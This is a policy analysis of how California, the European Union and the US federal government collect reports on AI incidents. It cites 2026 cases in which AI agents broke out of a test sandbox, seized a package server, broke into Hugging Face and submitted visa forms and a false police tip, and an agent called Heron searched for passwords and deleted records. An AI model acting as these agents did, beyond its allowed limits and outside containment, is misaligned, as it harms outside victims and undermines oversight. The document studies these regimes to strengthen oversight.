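Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require reports of only a few lines for many kinds of events and save detailed disclosure for the worst. Companies could send most reports periodically, and the state could stop requiring reports on a type of event once it understood that type well. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and explain later. Arnold and Llerena would select events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or that expose failures of safety and security. Those are good reasons to want a report but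 poor legal triggers, because a developer that has seen a behavior a hundred times may no longer find it unexpected.

Observable events would make better triggers. The table applies three definitions and a possible fourth to events from the summer and to Heron.

| Rule | Takeover of OpenAI's package server | Hugging Face break-in | Heron's 12 password searches in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as OES reads it | No report | No report | No report |
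| OpenAI's proposed definition | Probably outside it | Covered | Probably outside it |
| Near misses, as GovAI proposes | Report | Report | Depends on the definition |
| A list of observable events | Report | Report | A number in the next quarterly summary |

A short list of reportable events could cover cases where an agent gets onto a network its developer meant to keep it off, takes administrator rights nobody gave it, enters an outsider's system without permission, or falsifies its own logs. These events may be rare enough to report individually. Anthropic, for example, found only three incidents in its 141,006 cyber test runs. Other developers may have more, and falsified logs could turn out to be common, so a state would do well to try the list for a year before attaching large penalties.

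Lesser events could go into the quarterly summaries as counts. The 12 password searches would take up one line, and an official would notice if the count rose to 60 in the next summary. This would make the summaries more informative without requiring a separate report for every odd test result, though OES would need staff who know when a rising number matters.

Any threshold based on training compute also misses some dangerous systems. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York should take account of a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never see what its users do with it, so the duty to report would have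 to extend to the companies that deploy it. That would bring in thousands of companies, many with nobody trained to recognize an incident. Regulators would be much more likely to miss serious reports among the rest than they are with a handful of frontier developers.

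## The European Union: legal powers to demand information and test models

California's disaster agency can't demand the documents behind the reports it receives from AI developers, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to question developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and order changes, even before anything has gone wrong. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, 20 days after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents.

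### From the first notice to a fine

The Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the figure or learning that a model will reach it. If Heron were that large, the Commission would know about it during training. The notice wouldn't mention passwords, but officials would know which company to ask about them.

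Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

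- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Heron's deletion of two years of hospital orders might count as serious harm to property, but its attempt to use the expired password would not, because it caused no harm.

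Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The European Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. The panel can raise an alert before any harm has occurred, and the Commission can act without an alert.

The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text on information requests, lets the Commission ask for the documents that the Act already requires a developer to write, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A request doesn't require an incident, so an official who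 wondered what Heron does when it gets stuck could ask for the test report with the 12 password searches.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the software connection that customers use or through other technical means, including source code. It can also bring in independent experts to do the testing. Detailed rules on access, experts and confidentiality took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

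An evaluation could establish how often Heron looks for passwords. It would be less useful for finding a weakness in the developer's own computers, such as OpenAI's package server, because the officials would be testing only the model. They could ask for the server's records under Article 91, but they would have to know that the server mattered. The AI Office can also inspect premises and interview people, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. That power covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not the underlying models.

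Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine developers that intentionally or negligently breach the Act, including by ignoring such a request or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

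| Step | Does it need an incident? | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a model (Article 52) | No | A duty since August 2025; notices are confidential |
| Serious-incident report (Article 55) | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports |
| Panel alert (Article 90) | No | None |
| Information request (Article 91) | No | August and November 2026 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | No | None |
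| Corrective measures (Article 93) | No, but the Commission needs a breach or, to demand risk reduction, a serious concern from an evaluation | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | No, but the Commission needs an intentional or negligent breach | None |

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, and that xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta hasn't signed, but must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

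A signatory gives the AI Office two kinds of document before or around a release. The first is its safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and manage serious risks. The company must have this ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model. The second is a report on each model, which describes the model, the risks the company found, the tests and safeguards, and why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later.

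The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report or reply to it, so officials may read about Heron's habit on the day customers start using Heron. That would still be months before the hospital supplier's loss, and officials could follow up with an Article 91 request. But a company may never submit such a report for a model it keeps off the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of that kind.

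The Code also gives deadlines for incident reports, which the Act's "without undue delay" does not. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

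OpenAI recognized its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25. California's law, if it had applied, would have given the company until August 4. If the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's package server had counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due on July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face. The takeover probably didn't count, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

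The same gap appeared again in September, when the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. Nobody has explained which duty the report fell under, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, and the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behavior alone. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting it anyway, but officials can't count on every developer to do the same.

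The Commission has told developers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is much weaker than what US pilots get, because the Commission can still investigate what the report describes.

### Whom the Commission may tell

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for data it strictly needs. As adopted in 2024, the article still lets the Commission exchange information with authorities in the member states, and share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if they have signed an agreement that protects it adequately. The AI Office can also consult the scientific panel on sensitive cases, because the panel's members sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start work.

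The article also states that its confidentiality rules don't affect the authorities' rights and duties to spread warnings. So if Heron's makers reported the password searches, the Commission could tell other developers to look for the same behavior, as long as it left out the makers' confidential details. It has no duty to do this, and neither the other developers nor the victims have a right to be told. Australia might have learned about the Medicare intrusion sooner if OpenAI had reported it to the Commission in August, but only if the Commission had chosen to tell Australia.

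This is broader than California's arrangement. Whether it works better will depend on the agreements the Commission makes with other regulators, particularly in the United States, where most of the developers are based.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24 (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI), while the law firm's note on Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because a Commission spokesman confirmed on August 26 that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner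 responsible, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of August 29 and 30.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen said the Commission had left others out because it was already in close contact with them.

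The safety questions covered three subjects. The first was the security of software and buildings, including how developers would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The second was how much access developers give external testers and what developers do with the testers' safety recommendations. The third was how developers monitor a model once the public is using it.

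These were good questions. If OpenAI had answered honestly about containment in June, it would have had to mention the package server, provided the person writing the answer knew how the sandbox worked. But a developer describes its safeguards as it understands them, and on July 7 OpenAI thought it had repaired that server.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges a developer to supply information requested about a model. According to Euractiv, if a company didn't answer, the Commission would send a second request, and could fine the company if it ignored that one too. The note on Mondaq says that answering a simple request is optional for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, although the Commission can fine a company whose voluntary answer is misleading.

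### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission

On July 31, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about the summer's incidents before the public heard of them, according to The Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Yicai.

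The officials are in a better position to know, but Benifei's point is still partly valid. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20 and published its account on July 21, so it could have given the Commission about a day's notice at most. Anthropic could have given up to nine days' notice.

Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Until then, the Commission had not publicly named any recipient.

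On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time asking how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe and which models were responsible. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission asked because the companies' incident reports, though filed as the Act requires, didn't give it an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing.

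Wherever incident reporting is used, a company reports events one at a time, and only those it has found and thinks reportable. The authority can't tell whether three reports represent three incidents or thirty. Requesting a complete count is a sensible remedy, and the fine for incomplete answers gives companies some reason to comply.

A developer can count only the incidents it has found, and Anthropic found its incidents only by searching its old test runs. Article 91 lets the Commission ask for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That arguably includes the results of a new search through old logs, but a developer could argue that it only has to hand over what it already knows. The Commission should specify which logs it expects a company to search, and for what. Otherwise a company that searches thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and will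 look less safe.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission's powers may not cover the events it is asking about. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test that was supposed to be sealed.

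On the narrow reading, which some lawyers favor, the exemption covers what happened in July, because the agents were taking a test and most of them ran on a model OpenAI had never released. The exception for real-world testing doesn't easily fit. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and nobody at OpenAI intended to try the agents out on Hugging Face. The exemption also has a good purpose, since developers need to find out what a model does before they can make it safe.

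A Commission official takes the broader view that the Act can cover a model's escape from testing if the escape affects the EU market. The wording gives this some support, because the exemption protects the activities of research, testing and development, and breaking into another company's servers isn't any of these in the ordinary sense. Article 52 also shows that lawmakers wanted the Commission to know about some models before release.

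The broader view seems right about the exemption, but the Commission would also have to win a second argument. Article 55's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web points out. If OpenAI never did that with its internal model, it is hard to say which duty it broke, whether or not the test was exempt. One possible answer is in the Act's preamble, which suggests that a company's purely internal use of its own model falls outside these duties only if the use isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An intrusion that exposes private data might affect those rights. No court has considered this, and a preamble can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

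In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. (Herbosch is a member of the Commission's scientific panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity.) The break-in may have been only narrowly reportable, because only a small share of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI released. If all of them had run on the internal model, the Commission would have had no released model to cite.

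Even if the official's argument succeeds, it would let the Commission investigate only after an agent has escaped. An agent that is still leaving notes on its developer's package server has no effect on the EU market, so the Commission could not use the argument to ask about the warning signs in the weeks before a break-in.

The companies are answering for now, so nobody has had to settle the question. A developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have much more reason to contest it. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are already debating whether the Act needs an update. The clearest solution would be to apply the duties on containment and incident reporting to internal use of any model above the 10²⁵ threshold. Developers would lose some freedom to experiment in private, but they already have to tell the Commission that such a model exists, and the duties could be limited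 to tests in which the model has tools that can reach other computers.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament. The Next Web reported in July that the unit that enforces the rules had 36 people, and tportal counted 37. Any of these figures is small for a unit that has to read every model report, follow up incidents and supervise all the frontier developers that sell in Europe.

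Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and says that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission can get expert advice more easily than staff time. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a computer science professor at Oxford. The scientific panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack. On October 9, the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss models escaping control and how well people can still monitor them. The panel met again on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But these experts have other jobs,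 and holding a meeting does not amount to issuing an alert.

By early December, the Commission had announced no panel alert, model evaluation, corrective measure or fine under these rules. In November, Virkkunen was still describing investigations as something the Commission could open later, although Euronews described it as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. She also said that 11 weeks after sending its first requests, the AI Office was still analyzing the answers, which is slow compared with the pace of events in the summer.

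Some of this caution is reasonable for a regulator four months into using its powers, since a badly prepared case could lose in court and weaken later ones. The Commission also faces political pressure. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Researchers and civil-society groups have still urged the Commission to use its new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

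Because it has so few staff, the AI Office depends on others to tell it where to look. It has opened a complaints tool, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The whistleblower tool could be the most useful. An OpenAI responder who disagreed on June 27 with letting the cyber test continue could now tell the AI Office in confidence, and an official would know which records to request.

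## The US federal government: pre-release access and incident notification

For a little over a year, the US government had an early-warning rule similar to the EU's notice requirement for large models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold that California later adopted. A president can impose duties on companies by executive order only if a statute already grants that power, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industry's role in national defense. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. His administration replaced many of Biden's AI policies with ones meant to speed up development, as Albergotti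 reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025).

The same administration later began examining new models itself. In June 2026 it held back two companies' models, and in October it demanded that developers report incidents promptly. It has done most of this through agreements, public statements and pressure, because Congress hasn't passed a law giving it these powers.

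### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gives security agencies the leading role. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Treasury Department develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

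A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help officials choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses. The examination may therefore end well before the public release. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

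All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ropes & Gray's legal analysis *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order still sets up a substantial review process. TechTarget questions whether a company that wants federal contracts can refuse to take part in practice.

The tests are classified, and in August the White House said it would keep the rest of the framework secret too, according to De Mooy. The order doesn't define "covered frontier model", so a developer may have to ask whether it has one.

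Federal officials had examined unreleased models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is small and has stopped publishing its research, had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The order moved the lead from the center to agencies that normally work in secret. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed it, the administration reportedly told the center to stop issuing public reports on the models it had assessed.

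The new tests should catch a model that is unusually good at hacking. They are less suited to Heron, where the problem was a habit of looking for passwords. A model can have that habit without being skilled enough to qualify for review. The examination period also applies only to models planned for release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The company could have asked the government about that model during development, but it had little reason to.

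The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reports of software weaknesses and coordinate repairs. This could be the most useful part of the order for preventing incidents. When OpenAI told JFrog on July 6 about the flaw in its package server, a working clearinghouse could have warned other users of the product. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget year.

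### Two releases held back

In June the government made Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, over concern about their hacking abilities. De Mooy reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days and that the government imposed it through an export control order. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, are binding law, so Anthropic had to comply even though Executive Order 14409 made the review of its models voluntary. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a legal technology startup called Legion sued the government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

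On June 25, news outlets reported that the White House had told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for now, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices reportedly made the decision.

Nobody has publicly identified an export order or any other legal command behind the GPT-5.6 delay. De Mooy sees no legal basis for the government's informal process, only pressure and the developers' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products, which probably made that judgment easier.

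Hashim calls the result a licensing regime, although an order issued three weeks earlier had ruled out a licensing requirement. He is glad the government acted at all, but frustrated that it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

The GPT-5.6 delay also shows that a review of releases can miss more immediate dangers inside a company's own test environment. On June 26, a day after news of the delay came out, agents in OpenAI's cyber exercise took administrator control of the company's package server. At the time, officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6. In July, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

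### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Another order Trump signed that day tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why several names in this section use the term. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight. Each company will set controls on its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check them, bring in outside auditors, and give the findings to an independent committee of its board.

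The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the document says its measures could eventually become law. The accord covers training, where most of the summer's problems began and which the June order largely doesn't cover. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

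But none of the four layers sends information to the government, because the auditors' findings go to the company's board. An auditor who found Heron's 12 password searches would report them to a company that already knew about them. A board committee might take the searches more seriously than the managers did, but if it didn't, nobody outside the company would learn of them.

Administration officials met the signatories on December 3 and set dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls, including ones that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees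 meet by then to review compliance.

An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month before that meeting, which is enough time to read a company's policies but probably not to test whether they work. The dates still improve on the September text, since anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor. CNA lists no date for starting to report incidents to the government.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its demand

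Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will also review how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with the powers it already has.

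At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study risks in three areas, including control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState. The Force also agreed on a way to ensure that companies carry out the accord.

An incident soon tested the Force. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Anthropic's model had also sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The company found the incidents in late September, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, so the May application had gone unnoticed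 for more than three months.

The Force responded with a statement telling every AI company that it must promptly disclose incidents involving its models, repair the damage and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. The Force described notification as a national-security obligation and said it would not tolerate late reports. TVN24 and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* both cite Axios' observation that the statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement.

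Clayton said on October 17 that the Force was working on a process for timely and comprehensive incident reports, so that companies and agencies could identify harm and coordinate their response. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force was also considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that its statement had not already made reporting a legal duty.

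In an interview on October 12, Kupor went further than the accord. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance themselves and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word that they had done their work. Such checks would remedy the accord's main weakness, but the Force hasn't said what legal power officials would use to carry them out. Kupor pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, which mostly apply after someone has been harmed.

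### What the law requires

No federal statute specifically requires a frontier developer to report what its agents have done. The closest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will generally give organizations that run critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duty has not taken effect, because CISA's final rule was still under White House review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

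That rule would close little of the gap, because it mainly requires reports from the victims of attacks. A hospital supplier that lost its records to Heron might have to report the loss, but Heron's makers wouldn't have to report it merely because their model had caused it.

| Federal measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get a model | Voluntary |
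| Export control order, June | Suspension of Anthropic's models | Binding |
| Delay of GPT-5.6, June | A preview limited to approved customers | No legal basis made public |
| White House accord | Controls, auditors and a board committee | Voluntary |
| The Force's October statement | Prompt notice of incidents, and repair | No penalty or enforcement mechanism given |
| Guidance from three agencies, October | Notice to victims, and reports of incidents and near misses | Voluntary |

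The government can still pressure developers to comply with the October demand, because it buys AI products, controls exports and decides whom to prosecute. Anthropic's 19 days offline showed what it can do to a company that worries it. Most developers will probably report serious incidents for that reason. But they can't tell from a threat what counts as an incident or when a report is late, and a court has little to review. A statute with a definition, a deadline and a modest fine would give the government more reliable information than a vague demand backed by a possible shutdown.

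### Voluntary definitions for control incidents

The federal government has a good definition of what developers should report. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one (National Law Review, 2026).

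This definition doesn't require death, injury or a billion dollars in damage. The takeover of OpenAI's package server would count as a control incident even though it harmed nobody outside the company. Heron's attempt with the expired password would probably be a near miss. Its 12 password searches are harder to classify, because a developer could argue that they were neither significant nor likely to lead to anything.

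"Uninstructed" excludes actions that the operator or an attacker told the agent to take. If a hacker plants an instruction on a web page and Heron obeys it, the agencies don't treat that as a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, because a tricked agent needs a different repair from one that departed from its task unprompted, but it matters much less to a company whose records the agent deleted.

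The reporting practices ask developers to do the following:

- notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target
- give the victims' security staff timelines and transcripts
- meet any legal duty to report
- voluntarily send incidents and near misses to NIST's AI center and the NSA's AI security center, explaining why the agent acted as well as what it got into
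- tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible

Under the first of these practices, OpenAI would have told Australia about the Medicare intrusion without waiting for a regulator to ask. The request for an explanation is also sensible, because the right fix depends on why the agent acted.

But the practices are only recommendations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes NIST's description of the guidance as a "voluntary document". In the same month, the Force told companies that notification was mandatory, while three agencies invited them to share the same kind of information voluntarily. The Force could resolve much of this inconsistency by adopting the agencies' definitions, though it would still need a law to make them binding.

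Courts may give the guidance some force. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, so a victim's lawyer could ask why a company ignored it. NIST also plans to study what other information companies and agencies need to share, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Why security agencies might do this well

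Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that an ordinary regulator doesn't. The NSA can compare what a model does in a test with what foreign hackers already do, and judge whether the model would give them new capabilities. DW reports that in June the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a rare joint warning that new models were "fundamentally transforming" both cyberattack and defense. Keeping the tests classified also prevents developers from training their models on the questions.

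These agencies can also act on what they learn. If a new model finds a weakness in software that hospitals use, CISA can warn the hospitals, and trusted partners can repair their systems before the model is released. Early access is much more useful when defenders use the time this way than when officials only write an assessment.

The US government's speed is another advantage. It took Anthropic's models offline within weeks of signing its order, and told the company to help the affected organizations as soon as it learned of the visa forms. The European Commission was still analyzing answers to its first questions after 11 weeks. Some of the Commission's slowness comes from legal procedures that protect companies, so acting faster isn't entirely an advantage.

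Hatheway wants independent research institutes to test models as well, because security agencies concentrate on national security and may neglect matters such as privacy. She also doubts that a review co-designed with the companies under review can be independent. The Congressional Research Service warns that hackers may target the federal systems that hold details of the most capable models in one place.

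Monitoring also requires more than knowledge of hacking. The NSA is well placed to judge how dangerous an agent would be if it attacked, but it has no obvious advantage in working out why an agent told to finish an exercise would attack anyone, or whether its training encouraged the attack. The NIST center has more experience with such questions, so cutting it off from the public seems a poor use of the center.

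### Political discretion

The decision to shut down Anthropic's models may have been sound. Anthropic had itself withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, and the government soon held back GPT-5.6 over similar concerns. But officials had been at odds with the company for more than a year. Albergotti reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had angered White House staff by lobbying against a bill to block state AI laws and by hiring former Biden officials.

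The relationship had not improved by the time of the shutdown. According to Hashim, officials reportedly found Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "too difficult to talk to", and one of his cofounders took his place in White House meetings. Trump told Axios that he had regarded Anthropic as a national security threat but changed his mind after meeting Amodei, whom he found "nice" and "smart".

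None of this proves that politics influenced the order, but without published criteria, outside observers cannot tell whether it did, and Anthropic may not be able to either. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should avoid lobbying against the administration, or that it should send a more agreeable executive to Washington. It is bad for developers to draw these conclusions when the government wants them to report problems.

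Officials have the same discretion in choosing trusted partners. By August, about 100 organizations had early access to models, and the government had not published how it chose those organizations. Early access to a powerful new model gives a bank or software company an advantage over competitors without it, so officials could use access to reward friends.

The clash with Anthropic also left the government with less information, because NSA analysts who had been testing Mythos reportedly lost access to it. Officials who depend on voluntary access can lose it just when they are most worried about a model. A legal right of access doesn't depend on the government and the company staying on good terms.

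De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release but wants it to follow published rules. She points out that for decades, export controls on encryption gave companies a public threshold, based on key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the test questions secret.

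She also proposes a maximum period for each review, written reasons, a right of appeal and annual public figures on how many models the government reviewed. If the period ran out, the developer could release its model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This rule would be the best protection against political misuse, because officials who wanted more time would have to put their reasons on record. However, an understaffed agency might miss a deadline and let a dangerous model through.

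### Reports to a government that prosecutes

Pilots report candidly to NASA partly because it can't punish anyone. The federal arrangements for AI keep reporting much closer to prosecution. On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI. The task force will organize the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review (2026). Executive Order 14409 had already directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

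Prosecutors may therefore hear about an intrusion that a developer reports to the Force. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Force, and his agency can also take companies to court. Clayton says he wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with developers, but the administration has announced no safe harbor for what they tell him.

Lawyers are already adjusting to the October guidance. The National Law Review article on it suggests that companies should, where appropriate, investigate incidents under their lawyers' direction so that they can later keep the findings out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but it works against the guidance's purpose, because an engineer who knows that a lawyer will review every sentence is less likely to write that the team saw an alert and ignored it.

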